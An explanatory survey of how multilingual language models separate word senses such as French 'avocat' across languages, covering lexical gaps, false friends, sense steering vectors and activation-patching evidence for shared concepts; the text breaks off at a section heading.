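# Word senses across languages inside language models, and the steering vectors that separate them

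## What it means to separate word senses across languages

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in many languages to predict how a text continues. Those languages divide up meaning differently. French uses one word, *avocat*, for both a lawyer and an avocado. German has a single word, *Waldeinsamkeit*, for the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature, while English needs a phrase. It is an open question to what extent a model's languages share one representation of a meaning, and how the model separates two meanings of the same word.

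One way to investigate how a model separates word senses is to add a vector (a list of numbers) to its internal state while it writes and see whether the output moves from one meaning towards the other. This is called a *steering vector*, and one that favours a single sense of a word is a *sense vector*. No known study has built a sense vector for an ambiguous word and then tested it in a language that lacks the sense or the word, so the evidence that it might work comes from related experiments.

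*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2026) defines a *sense* as one conventional meaning of a word form. A *concept* is a meaning considered apart from any word for it. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) writes concepts in capitals, so CAT is the meaning that English *cat* and German *Katze* share, and LAWYER likewise belongs to no one language.

### The example of "avocat"

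The French-English-Malay dictionary has two entries for *avocat*, one translated as "barrister" and the other as "avocado (pear)". Only the lawyer sense has a feminine form, *avocate*. The Office québécois de la langue française, Quebec's language authority, also has two records: *avocat, avocate* for the member of the bar, with "lawyer" as the English term, and *avocat* for the fruit.

The two senses of *avocat* have different histories. The American Heritage Dictionary's *avocado* entry traces the fruit's name to Nahuatl *āhuacatl*, through American Spanish *aguacate*, and says the name was probably influenced by an obsolete Spanish word *avocado* that meant "lawyer". *Avocat* is therefore a homonym, a form with unrelated meanings. Linguists often reserve "polysemy" for related meanings, though Svozil, like many who work on language models, uses it for both. Related senses can overlap,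 which makes an unrelated pair convenient for a first experiment. Lawyers and avocados are clearly distinct, and each has an everyday English word, so a reader can quickly tell which one an English text is about.

### Three kinds of mismatch

French *avocat* covers two meanings that English splits between *lawyer* and *avocado*. The ambiguous word can also be the English one. *Duty* can mean a tax or an obligation, which French separates as *droit* and *devoir*. Translation does not always separate senses, however. *One Sense per Translation* (2021) points out that *interest* keeps several of its senses in French *intérêt*, so translating it into French does not separate those. Partial overlap is also common. English *mole* can mean an animal or a mark on the skin; in *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025), the Hindi counterpart *til* covers the mark on the skin but not the animal,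 and has a further sense that *mole* lacks.

*Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) defines a *lexical gap* as a concept without a single-word equivalent in the target language, even if speakers can express it with several words. Its examples are German *Schadenfreude*, joy at another's misfortune, and Japanese *komorebi*, sunlight filtering through trees. We can't tell from a lexical gap alone whether a model can represent the concept while processing the language that lacks the word.

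*False friends* are words in different languages that share a spelling but differ in meaning. For example, *gift* means a present in English and poison in German. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) contrasts this example with *blind*, which has the same spelling and meaning in both languages. *Gift* need not be ambiguous within either language, but the model has to identify the language of the text to tell which meaning applies.

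One word can show more than one of these mismatches. Dutch *monster* can mean the same as English *monster*, but it can also mean a sample, so it is both a friend and a false friend. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) reports leaving such words out of its vocabulary manipulation. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022) gives the example of Korean, which has separate words for cooked and uncooked rice but none for rice in general. As with *avocat*, one word corresponds to two in the other language, but English *rice* is general rather than ambiguous. Because Korean lacks a word for the general concept, this is also a gap.

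The phrase "a sense missing from a language" can refer to either a split or a gap. The fruit sense of *avocat* is missing from English because of a split: English has words for both the lawyer and the fruit, but no word that means both. The sense of *Waldeinsamkeit* is missing because of a gap, since English has no word for the concept.

These two situations need different tests. Suppose a researcher builds a vector for *avocat* from French sentences (the *construction language*) and tries it in English (the *test language*). English has no word that means both "lawyer" and "avocado," as *avocat* does, so the English prompt has to leave both concepts open, as in "She spent the morning looking for a good". The researcher can then measure whether the vector makes "lawyer" more likely and "avocado" less likely. English has no single word for *Waldeinsamkeit*, so a researcher testing a German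 vector for it has to judge longer passages and show that they convey solitude among trees, not just solitude. Dumas and colleagues name *Waldeinsamkeit* as an example of the language-specific concepts that their experiments left out.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. Before a transformer processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a number that gives its position in a large table of vectors, which the model learned in training. The number doesn't reflect the token's meaning, so in Svozil's example, token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20. Every occurrence of a token starts from the same vector, so *avocat* starts out identical in a sentence about a trial and in one about a salad.

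False friends can start out identical too. Tokenizers for many languages naturally produce tokens that those languages share, as Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, note. Where the English and the foreign word yield the same token, only the surrounding text can tell them apart. (Small differences matter here: German capitalises its nouns, and *Gift* and *gift* may well be different tokens.)

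The model then passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. After each layer, every token position has a new vector, its *hidden state*. Dumas and colleagues write the step for the token at position i and layer j as

h_i(j) = h_i(j−1) + f_j( h_1(j−1), …, h_i(j−1) )

Here h_i(j) is the hidden state after layer j, and f_j is everything the layer computes from the states at that position and earlier ones. The plus sign matters most for steering, since it means that a layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that this is why the running sum is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a final calculation turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

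The hidden states for two occurrences of a word therefore diverge as layers add information from the context. The "bank" of "central bank" and the "bank" of "river bank" start with the same vector and can end with different hidden states. Under the formula, a position in a model of this type receives information only from itself and earlier positions. In *il a mangé un avocat* ("he ate an avocado"), the verb can already have shaped the hidden state at *avocat*. In *l'avocat était mûr* ("the avocado was ripe"), the word that identifies the sense comes after the noun, so only later positions can reflect it. A similar issue arises when the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens. Dumas and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token as the likely place for the word's concept.

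### Adding a vector and replacing a state

Steering changes a hidden state by a sum:

h' = h + αv

The original state is h, the steering vector is v, and the *strength* α is a number that the researcher chooses. If v points from the fruit sense of *avocat* towards the lawyer sense, a positive α should favour the lawyer sense and a negative α the fruit sense. When α is zero, the model runs as normal. The researcher also chooses the layer and token positions at which to add the vector. The later layers then process h' like any other state.

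To obtain v, researchers commonly collect hidden states from two sets of examples that differ in the property of interest, and subtract one set's average from the other's. Wendler (2024), in *Steering large language models*, explains the reasoning for a vector that changes the output language. If all the states in the first set share a part z₁, and those in the second share a part z₂, the averages are z₁ + μ and z₂ + μ, where μ is the average of everything else. Subtracting the first average from the second leaves z₂ − z₁, but only if μ is the same in both sets. Subtraction was used to separate word senses before today's models existed. *Trans-gram, Fast Cross-lingual Word-embeddings* (2016) used it to bring out the railway sense of French *train*, which also appears in the progressive *en train de*, by subtracting the vector for *sta*, which forms the progressive in Italian.

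*Activation patching* is a more drastic intervention because it replaces a hidden state entirely. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, copies a hidden state, and substitutes it for a hidden state in a run on a target prompt. In terms of the steering formula, this is equivalent to adding the difference between the source and target states, with α equal to 1. That difference changes with every pair of prompts, whereas a steering vector stays the same. Patching shows what a particular state can cause, but it transfers everything in the state together, including the concept, the language and whatever else the source prompt contributed. A sense vector should shift only the meaning and leave the rest of h in place, and a successful patch does not guarantee that any single vector can do this.

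### Concept plus language as a hypothesis

Why should a vector from French sentences do anything sensible in English? Wendler offers a simple picture under which it would. A hidden state z is a sum of parts:

z = z_concept + z_language + z_rest

In his version, the middle term is the language in which the model is about to write. If this account is correct, subtracting two French states that differ only in concept would cancel the language part and leave z_LAWYER − z_AVOCADO. The same subtraction in English would give the same result, so a vector computed from French would also be the English vector.

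Some methods for *language vectors*, which change the language of the output or of the processing, depend on the same assumption. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) averages hidden states over texts in one language, then subtracts the average over all languages for the same translated texts, on the assumption that this second average contains only content. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that adding differences between languages improves accuracy across 19 languages and three models when the models work from examples in the prompt. These gains do not show that the sum describes the hidden states accurately.

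As written, the equation always holds, because z_rest can include whatever the other two terms leave out. It becomes testable once z_rest is not allowed to depend on the particular pairing of concept and language. Statisticians call such a dependence an *interaction*. If LAWYER in French differs from LAWYER in English by more than the general difference between the two languages, the excess is an interaction, and it does not cancel in the subtraction.

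Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, measured how much concept and language each contribute to the states of the encoder, which reads the input, in the translation model NLLB-200. He used 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. For words on their own, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variance, the language for 25.7%, and the pairing of the two for the remaining 29.6%. Because each concept had only one state in each language, that last share also includes quirks of individual words, some of which are ambiguities. Several of the concepts that agreed least across languages have English words with two senses, such as *bark* and *fly*, and Mathewson names ambiguity and rarity as likely reasons for the low agreement. The additive picture may therefore fit worst for ambiguous words, whose senses a sense vector is meant to separate.

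Some interaction between concept and language does not refute the additive picture. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, trained small networks on artificial languages and split their internal states into a part for the word, a part for its grammatical class and an interaction. Even when the language was purely additive, networks with a common nonlinear component showed a detectable but tiny interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. In six pretrained transformers, the interaction grew from layer to layer. These experiments studied grammatical class rather than language, but in both cases the interaction's size matters relative to the distance between the two concepts, measured at the layer where one steers. If the difference between LAWYER and AVOCADO points in a largely different direction in French than in English, the additive picture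 is false for that pair, even if it fits well on average.

Dumas and colleagues consider a stricter form of the hypothesis, in which concept and language occupy perpendicular sets of directions, so that each can vary without affecting the other. The alternative they consider is that the two are always entangled, but their patching results favour independence for simple concepts. Concept and language vectors can be added together without being perpendicular. However, if a language direction v overlaps with a concept direction u, adding v also changes the component along u in proportion to the overlap. Svozil calls this effect cross-talk.

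Information about language may not be confined to one removable part of the state. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could still identify the language after the directions estimated to represent it were removed. Either the estimate missed some directions, or the rest of the state also contains some information about language.

Failure can also show in a model's output. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes an experiment on models that answer questions about images of coloured shapes, in which the outputs of 16 attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between positions) were replaced with outputs from a run in another language. In a model with about 4 billion parameters, the answer switched language but kept its original concept in 93.0% of cases. In a model with about 2 billion, this happened in only 23.7% of cases, and in 55.7% the model copied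 the source run's word outright, so the concept changed along with the language. A French sense vector could have the opposite problem, turning an English text into French as well as steering it towards lawyers.

### The order of work

These risks determine the order of the steps in an experiment. The researcher first chooses words and establishes which mismatch each one represents. The researcher then checks that the model shares the relevant concepts between the two languages, because otherwise there is little reason to expect a vector to carry over. The next step is to locate the layers and token positions at which the senses separate, build the vector from states taken there, and apply it in the test language at several strengths. Finally, the researcher tests whether the sense changed in the output and whether the language, fluency and the rest of the content stayed the same.

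## Choosing test words and establishing what a language lacks

A researcher can find splits and false friends by comparing dictionary entries in the two languages. Gaps are harder to establish, because dictionaries mostly list words that exist.

### Finding split words and false friends

The usual starting point is WordNet, a database of English that groups words into *synsets*. The words in a synset can replace one another in at least one context without changing the meaning. Each synset stands for one concept, so the synsets that contain a word list its senses. BabelNet covers many languages, and one of its synsets can hold words from several of them. To find split words, a researcher can take a French word that appears in two synsets and compare the English words in each. For *avocat*, one synset should contain *lawyer* and the other *avocado*, with no English word in both.

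The same lookup helps identify false friends. If two languages share a spelling but no synset lists it for both, the two words have no recorded meaning in common. If the words share some synsets but not others, the spelling is a partial friend, like Dutch *monster*, and the researcher should leave it out.

WordNet is often too fine-grained for this purpose. BabelNet, which builds on it, has 15 senses for the English noun *order*, and few readers could tell all of them apart in a model's output. For *EVOKE*, a dataset of Korean and English emotion words, Jung, Shin and Bergen (2026) asked annotators whether a word's senses belong to different domains and whether they are systematically related. The same two questions can be used to filter split words. For *low*, the answer to both is yes, since English speakers regularly describe sadness in terms of height. The colour and mood senses of *blue*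 also belong to different domains but are not systematically related, so *blue*, like *avocat*, is the better choice for a first experiment.

### One sense per translation

A translation can label the sense of an ambiguous word. If a translator renders *avocat* as "avocado", the French text was about the fruit. This works when each sense has its own translations, a condition that *One Sense per Translation* states formally. Let T(s) be the set of words in the other language that translate sense s. Then for any two senses of the word,

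T(s₁) ∩ T(s₂) = ∅

In other words, no translation appears in both sets. For *avocat*, T(LAWYER) might contain *lawyer*, *attorney* and *barrister*, while T(AVOCADO) contains *avocado*.

In the paper's test on BabelNet, which covered 17,000 to 21,000 ambiguous English words for each target language, this condition held for 59.5% of the words in Italian, 77.4% in Polish and 75.7% in Chinese. These figures may be too high, because an empty set of translations overlaps with nothing, so a word can meet the condition just because BabelNet lacks some of its translations.

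When the condition fails, the translation is ambiguous too. Italian *ricordo* can translate *memory* both as a particular recollection and as the mental faculty, and French *ordre* translates all 15 senses of *order*. These words are hard to use in a steering experiment. If a vector moved a model from one sense of *order* to another, the French output could contain *ordre* either way, so a researcher would have to read the rest of the sentence to detect the change because counting words would show no effect.

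A label can also be wrong even when the word passes the lookup. The paper also used an English-Italian corpus in which people had already marked the sense of each word. It automatically labelled an ambiguous English word whenever a multilingual wordnet gave exactly one concept shared by the word and its Italian translation. Of 19,179 labels, 15,545 (81%) were correct. In earlier work that the paper cites, the same researchers argue that unrelated senses have separate translations with very few exceptions. Homonyms are therefore safer to label, which is another reason to begin with words like *avocat*.

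### How often translators disagree

In *Separated by an Un-common Language*, Leviant and Reichart (2015) translated two well-known sets of English word pairs into Russian, Italian and German. The two translators for each language often chose different words.

| Target language | WordSim353 (700 words) | SimLex-999 (1,998 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 12.1% | 17.7% |
| Italian | 8.1% | 9.8% |
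| German | 16.1% | 19.8% |

These rates give a rough idea of how often an English word has no single obvious counterpart. They are not a count of gaps, because two translators can disagree over a pair of good synonyms or agree on a poor equivalent. The translators also used the other word in the pair as context to pick a sense, so *plane* next to *car* became the word for an aircraft. They knew of no German, Italian or Russian word that covers both the aircraft and the geometric plane. Where the other word did not help, as with *portray* next to *decide*, they chose a sense at random and kept it for all three languages. Leviant and Reichart also dropped the pair *coast* and *shore*, because none of the target languages had two different words for them.

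*Multi-SimLex* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020), a larger resource of the same type, has similar limits. It contains 1,888 word pairs in each of 12 languages, with human ratings of how similar the words in each pair are. On a sample of 100 pairs, independent translators chose the same word 84.8% of the time on average, and 78.0% for French. The instructions allowed approximate translations and phrases. Mandarin has separate words for older and younger brothers, so translators picked the one that fitted the pair better, or chose arbitrarily if neither did. Estonian uses *puit* for both *wood* and *timber*, so translators used a compound meaning "wood material" for *timber* to keep the two distinct.

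These choices suit a dataset of similarity ratings, but they hide the mismatches that a steering experiment needs. Multi-SimLex can supply ordinary words for comparison, but it can't establish that two words are equivalent or that a language lacks a word. Its paper does mention some useful splits. For example, Italian uses *pelle* for the skin on a body and *buccia* for the skin on a fruit, while Croatian *vrijeme* means both time and weather.

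### Establishing a lexical gap

A BabelNet synset with no French words may mean that French has no word for that sense, or only that nobody has added the word yet. According to *One Sense per Translation*, BabelNet had an Italian translation for every sense of only 47.4% of the ambiguous English words tested, and the figures for Polish and Chinese were lower. Some of the missing translations are real gaps and others are omissions. Jung, Cohen and Bergen found a similar omission in a Korean wordnet, which gave no English counterpart for the Korean word for a safe, even though English has both *safe* and *vault*.

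The opposite error is to fill a gap with a loose equivalent. Jung, Cohen and Bergen note that BabelNet and similar resources often leave out language-specific words or attach approximate translations to them. *Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity* (Khalilia, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a substitute can change the meaning of a sentence. Arabic has no word for *cider*, and both Google Translate and ChatGPT turned a warning not to give cider to a child into a warning about apple juice.

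The Universal Knowledge Core is a multilingual database that records gaps explicitly. It has one layer of concepts shared between languages and a separate lexicon for each language. For a given concept, a lexicon can contain a word, a statement that the language has no word, or nothing, so users can tell a known gap from a missing entry. A lexicon can also hold concepts that only one language expresses, such as halal beef, which Arabic has a term for.

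Coverage of lexical gaps depends on which subjects researchers have studied, and kinship is the best documented. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* drew on anthropological records, Wiktionary and native speakers to identify 37,370 kinship gaps in 699 languages, by Khalilia and colleagues' count. Their own study of food terms found 2,140 gaps for English and Arabic, 1,532 of them in English, and 951 for Indonesian and Banjarese, a language of Borneo. For a word outside these subjects, such as *Waldeinsamkeit*, a researcher will probably have to collect the evidence from scratch.

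Khalilia and colleagues provide a good model for establishing that a language lacks a word. Workers see a word and its definition in the source language and decide whether the target language can express that meaning in a word. If it can, they choose the equivalent from a list or add one that is missing. The workers must be native speakers of the target language, since saying that a language has no word for something takes deep knowledge of it. The researchers then run the comparison in the other direction, which matters because earlier projects mostly started from English and looked for gaps only in the other language. They also measure agreement between workers and send disputed answers to a linguist.

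In *Translation-based Lexicalization Generation and Lexical Gap Detection*, Li, Hauer and colleagues automate the search for lexical gaps using machine translation and relations between broader and narrower concepts. They infer a gap when their method produces no word for a concept. This helps find candidates, but a translation system's failure to produce a word is weaker evidence than a native speaker's judgment.

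*EVOKE* already identifies Korean and English emotion words that have no equivalent in the other language. Two bilingual speakers checked each word against two bilingual dictionaries and definitions in both languages, and accepted only single-word translations. They found no English equivalent for 51 of 1,427 Korean words (3.58%) and no Korean equivalent for 55 of 1,399 English words (3.93%).

Some of these gaps can be filled with a phrase. *Moody* has no single-word equivalent in Korean, but Korean has a phrase that means roughly "having severe changes of mood". For 답답하다 (*dapdaphada*), the discomfort of having one's expectations frustrated by a person or situation, the dataset's creators found neither an English word nor a conventional English phrase. A researcher can therefore test for *moody* by looking for the known phrase in the model's output, but testing for *dapdaphada* needs longer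 answers, such as definitions.

### Detecting gaps from a model's embeddings

Jung, Cohen and Bergen tested whether a language model's vectors can be used to identify gap words. They took adjectives from *EVOKE* that sound natural in both "I am X" and "I feel X". Of these, 19 in Korean and 27 in English were gap words. For comparison, they used 209 Korean and 235 English words that each had one listed translation.

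They put every word into the sentence "I am X" or its Korean equivalent and ran it through models trained on only Korean and English. From each model they took the first layer's hidden states, the last layer's, and the average of the last four layers', plus a whole-sentence vector where one was available. When a word had several tokens, they averaged its token vectors. They kept the 10 combinations of model and vector type that best separated true translation pairs from mismatched ones.

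The researchers then processed each combination in four ways. They left the vectors unchanged, reduced them to 256 dimensions, rotated one language's vectors to match the other's, or both reduced and rotated them. They repeated this for 100 random splits of the comparison words into training and test sets, which gave 10 × 4 × 100 = 4,000 embedding spaces for each source language.

In each space, they found the nearest word in the other language and recorded its similarity. Some words are close to almost everything, so they used a measure called CSLS that corrects for this:

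CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here cos(x, y) is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and r is a word's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A word that is close to many words in the other language therefore needs a closer match to get a high score.

Gap words tended to have weaker matches than comparison words in 94% of the spaces for Korean and 97% for English. The *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen gap word has a weaker match than a randomly chosen comparison word. The criterion is lenient, since a space counts if its AUC is even slightly above 0.5, which is chance. The 4,000 spaces also reuse the same gap words and only five models, so they amount to far fewer than 4,000 independent tests.

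The researchers next trained a classifier on the similarity scores from the spaces without rotation, testing it on each word after training it on all the others. Its AUC was 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English. With a cut-off of 0.5 on the predicted probability, it found 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones. It missed 기고만장하다 (*gigomanjanghada*), which has two senses and is a gap in only one of them, and *lovesick*, a compound.

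The classifier also flagged many words that do have translations. The paper calls its precision "moderate" without giving the number of false positives, but the published figures imply a minimum. If a share f of the comparison words is above the cut-off, the remaining 1 − f all rank below the 18 Korean gap words that the classifier found, so the AUC must be at least (18/19)(1 − f). With an AUC of 0.81, f must be at least about 14%, even allowing for rounding, or at least 30 of the 209 Korean comparison words. The same calculation gives at least 49 of the 235 English ones.

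| | Korean words | English words |
|---|---|---|
| Gap words | 19 | 27 |
| Comparison words | 209 | 235 |
| Spaces where gap words had weaker matches | 94% | 97% |
| Classifier AUC | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gap words found | 18 | 26 |
| False positives (calculated minimum) | 30 | 49 |

At best, a little over a third of the flagged words were real gaps. The method can still save work if bilingual experts check only the flagged words, as Jung, Cohen and Bergen recommend.

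A low similarity score does not show that the model lacks the concept. The method compares a Korean word with single English words, and a gap word by definition has no single-word equivalent. A model could represent *dapdaphada* when processing an English description of the feeling, and the word's score would still be low. Even for test words with known translations, the nearest word in the unchanged spaces was the listed translation only about 42% of the time in either direction.

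The conclusion is also limited because the study used vectors from the first and last few layers, not the middle ones. A short sentence frame also provides little context for distinguishing the senses of a word that has several. To find out whether a model can use a concept in a language that has no word for it, a researcher has to test the model's behaviour or intervene on its hidden states.

### Scoring the answers

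A good test word can still give misleading results if researchers score it by only one translation, because a sense often has several valid ones. In *EVOKE*, 33.67% of English words and 38.19% of Korean words have two or more equivalents in the other language. Korean 우울하다 (*uulhada*) has six: *depressed*, *dismal*, *gloomy*, *low*, *down* and *blue*. If a researcher scores *avocat* only by the probability of "lawyer", a vector that makes "attorney" more likely will seem to have failed. The researcher should list the acceptable answers for each sense before the experiment and add up their probabilities.

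Tokens cause another problem, because different words can begin with the same one. Suppose a tokenizer keeps *organ* whole but splits *organizer* into *organ* and *izer*. The probability of the token *organ* then includes both words. To separate them, the researcher has to continue to the end of the word:

P(*organizer*) = P(*organ*) × P(*izer* | *organ*)

For the word *organ* itself, the second factor is the probability that the next token starts a new word or is punctuation. A simpler solution is to exclude answers whose first tokens clash. Tokenizers differ, so the researcher has to check for clashes again with each model.

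Senses also differ in frequency. A model may strongly prefer "lawyer" to "avocado" before any steering, and a test that only records the most likely answer can miss a real effect. Suppose the lawyer words have a probability of 0.20 and the avocado words 0.01. A vector towards the fruit sense changes these to 0.10 and 0.05. "Lawyer" is still ahead, but the ratio has fallen from 20 to 2. The researcher can capture this with the log-odds,

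S = log( P(lawyer words) / P(avocado words) )

and subtract the value of S without the vector from the value with it. In this example, the change is log(2) − log(20), or about −2.3. The probabilities themselves also belong in the results, because a large change in the ratio means little if both sets of words remain very unlikely.

### A checklist for test words

The following conditions are a practical proposal based on the evidence above. A word should enter the test set only if it meets every condition that applies to it.

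1. The researcher has labelled the word as a split, a gap or a false friend for this pair of languages and this direction.
2. For a split, the two senses are easy to tell apart, and their translations in the test language do not overlap.
3. For a false friend, the two words share no common meaning.
4. For a gap, native speakers of the test language have confirmed that it has no single word for the concept. An empty database entry or a low similarity score is not enough.
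5. For a gap, the researcher has noted whether the test language has a conventional phrase for the concept.
6. At least two people fluent in both languages have checked the entry, even if it comes from a published dataset, since native speakers have found errors in those.
7. Each sense has a full list of acceptable answers, written before anyone sees the steered output.
8. Under the model's tokenizer, no answer for one sense starts with the same token as an answer for the other, unless the researcher scores whole words.
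9. Without steering, the model gives both senses a measurable probability on the test prompts, and the researcher has recorded those values. For a gap word, the baseline is a set of unsteered passages.

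## Checking whether languages share a concept

A vector built from French sentences about lawyers can work in English only if the hidden states for LAWYER in the two languages have something in common. Activation patching can test this. The researcher takes the hidden state for a concept from a prompt in one pair of languages, puts it into a prompt in another pair, and checks whether the model still produces the right word. Dumas and colleagues did this with translation prompts, mainly in Llama 2 7B, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31.

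### The translation prompts

Each prompt gives five examples of single-word translations and then a new word to translate. For German to Italian and the word *Buch* ("book"), the last line is

Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "

The next token should be the start of *libro*. To get the probability of BOOK in Italian, Dumas and colleagues add up the first-token probabilities of every Italian word BabelNet lists for the concept. They leave out pairs of concepts whose words begin with the same token.

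In the main experiment, the model translates one concept from German to Italian in the source prompt and a different concept from French to Chinese in the target prompt. If the concepts are BOOK and LEMON, the researchers track four possible answers, the Italian and Chinese words for each concept. They used 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts.

### Patching one layer at the last token

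The first experiment patches the last token of the prompt, which is the quotation mark that opens the answer. The researchers copy its state after layer j of the source run and put it in the same place in the target run:

h_last(j) in the target run ← h_last(j) in the source run

The remaining layers then run as usual. Repeating this for each layer gives three ranges with different results.

| Layer patched | Most likely answer | In the example |
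|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | Target concept in the target language | LEMON in Chinese |
| 12–16 | Target concept in the source language | *limone*, LEMON in Italian |
| 17–31 | Source concept in the source language | *libro*, BOOK in Italian |

The boundaries are approximate. In the middle range, the model still translates the French word for lemon, but into Italian. The state at the quotation mark therefore already determines the output language, but not yet the concept.

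The early patches change nothing, perhaps because the state contains no information about the task yet, or perhaps because the two prompts have the same information there. To find out which, the researchers patched from prompts that had the usual layout but random words in random languages, so there was no task to infer. Up to layer 11, the model still translated correctly. When they patched from a bare prompt with no examples, performance began to fall at layer 4. They suggest that from this layer on, the quotation mark's state includes the fact that a translation comes next, which is the same for all prompts with this layout.

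The middle range is less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where the probability of *limone* has a smaller peak. In these models, the layers that determine the language may overlap more with those that determine the concept.

### Independent or entangled

None of these patches makes the model answer with BOOK in Chinese. That answer would show that a concept can be moved to a new language without its original language. But at the quotation mark, the model sets the output language before the concept, so a state that contains BOOK already contains Italian.

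Dumas and colleagues consider two hypotheses. If the model represents concept and language independently, it identifies the concept and the output language separately, and its last layers turn the concept into a word in that language. If the two are entangled, the model represents the concept BOOK differently in German and French, and it needs a separate mapping for each pair of languages.

To get BOOK in Chinese, the researchers patched the last token of the word to be translated, which comes earlier in the prompt. They replaced its state after layer j and every later layer, because the concept seems to reach the quotation mark over several layers (about 16 to 20). When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for book with high probability. With a later start, LEMON has already reached the quotation mark.

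Both hypotheses can explain this result, though. An entangled model could apply its German-to-Chinese mapping to the German state.

### Averaging one concept over several languages

The deciding test uses several source prompts, S₁ to S_k, which all translate the same concept but between different languages. The researchers average the states at the last token of the word and patch in the average:

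h_word(i) in the target run ← (1/k) × [ h_word(i) in S₁ + … + h_word(i) in S_k ], for every layer i from j onwards

Suppose concept and language are independent and each state is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part. The average is then

z_C + (1/k) × (z_language 1 + … + z_language k)

If the model represents concept and language separately, averaging representations across languages leaves the concept part the same and mixes only the language parts. If concept and language are entangled, the average blends different language-specific concepts. The model has no mapping for such a blend, so the probability of the right Chinese word should fall.

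The source prompts translated from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. Patching from these prompts together gave the right Chinese word a higher probability than patching from a single source prompt.

The gain from averaging depends on having different languages, rather than just smoothing out the effect of the particular examples in each prompt. When the researchers averaged over five different sets of examples but kept the languages fixed at German and Italian, the probability did not rise. They compare averaging over languages to a majority vote, in which the other languages can correct for one whose word the model represents poorly. Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B all showed the same improvement.

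### A replication without the target languages

This test has a weakness because Chinese was both one of the input languages for the average and the language of the answer. Part of the average therefore came from the word the model had to produce, an advantage that the German-Italian control did not have.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing source prompts that use neither English nor either of the target prompt's languages. When the target prompt translates from French to English, this leaves 42 source language pairs, made from seven languages. They also use more varied concepts (398 nouns from Multi-SimLex, in 256 pairs) and count an answer as correct only if the whole word is right. Their main model is EuroLLM 1.7B, which they tested at 26 points in its training.

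For most language pairs, patching in the average gave the right word at least as often as ordinary translation of the same concept, even early in training. When the source and target prompts used the same two languages, patching did no better than ordinary translation and sometimes worse. The gains therefore don't come from patching itself, though some of them were changes of sense rather than better translations.

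When the output language was Russian or Chinese, patching did not raise accuracy above the model's ordinary accuracy when translating from English. This suggests that the average helps by replacing input words that the model represents poorly, rather than by giving the model a better version of the concept than a well-represented language provides.

### Could the states just be similar?

An average could also succeed if each language had its own version of a concept and those versions were merely close together. To see why, add the interaction from the first section to the sum. The state for concept C in language ℓ is then

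z_C + z_ℓ + e_(C,ℓ)

where e is whatever is particular to that concept in that language. Under strict independence, e is zero. Suppose instead that every e has length s and that they point in unrelated directions. Their average over k languages has a length of about s/√k, which for five languages is 45% of s. Averaging thus removes much of the evidence against independence, and it could raise the probability of the right word even if the interaction is large.

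The test is evidence against the extreme version of entanglement, in which the languages share nothing that remains after averaging. But it can't distinguish a model with one shared concept from a model with several similar ones. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that concept and language may still be entangled in subtler ways.

The difference matters for a sense vector because a vector built only from French keeps the whole French interaction. Let d be the distance between the shared parts of LAWYER and AVOCADO, and suppose s is half of d. Leaving out the language part, the French state for LAWYER is 0.5d from the shared LAWYER and about 1.12d from the shared AVOCADO, so a patch would probably produce the right word. But the vector from AVOCADO to LAWYER in French and the same vector in English would have a cosine similarity of only

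d² / (d² + 2s²) = 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

If the researcher averaged the vector over five other languages, its similarity to the English vector would be about 0.78. The patching experiments did not measure s, so these numbers only illustrate how a patch can succeed completely while a steering vector transfers only in part.

The errors that Körner and colleagues found fit the idea that averages often end up near the right concept but not exactly on it. Native speakers classified more of the answers as partly right than as completely wrong. Typical near misses include *dress* for *skirt* and *drink* for *liquor*. A near miss does little harm when the alternatives are a lawyer and a fruit, but it would matter for *Waldeinsamkeit*, where the nearest English concept may be ordinary solitude.

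Whole sentences offer a different kind of evidence that language and meaning are separable. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that matter for each. They corrupted the example translations in a prompt, either by putting them in a mixture of languages or by replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output from intact prompts, and measured how much this helped the model predict the correct next token.

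In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning are mostly separate, but they overlap more than chance would predict. The heads in both sets make up 13% of all the heads in either, so about 23% of each set also belongs to the other, compared with 5% for sets chosen at random.

When the researchers added the average outputs of about 1% of the heads of each kind, the model translated without instructions about as well as it did with them. An average over many sentences can't contain the meaning of any one of them, so these meaning heads supply the instruction to write an equivalent sentence. This result supports separating the output language from the rest of the translation task, but it provides little evidence about whether the model's concept LAWYER is the same in French and English.

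### What picturable nouns leave open

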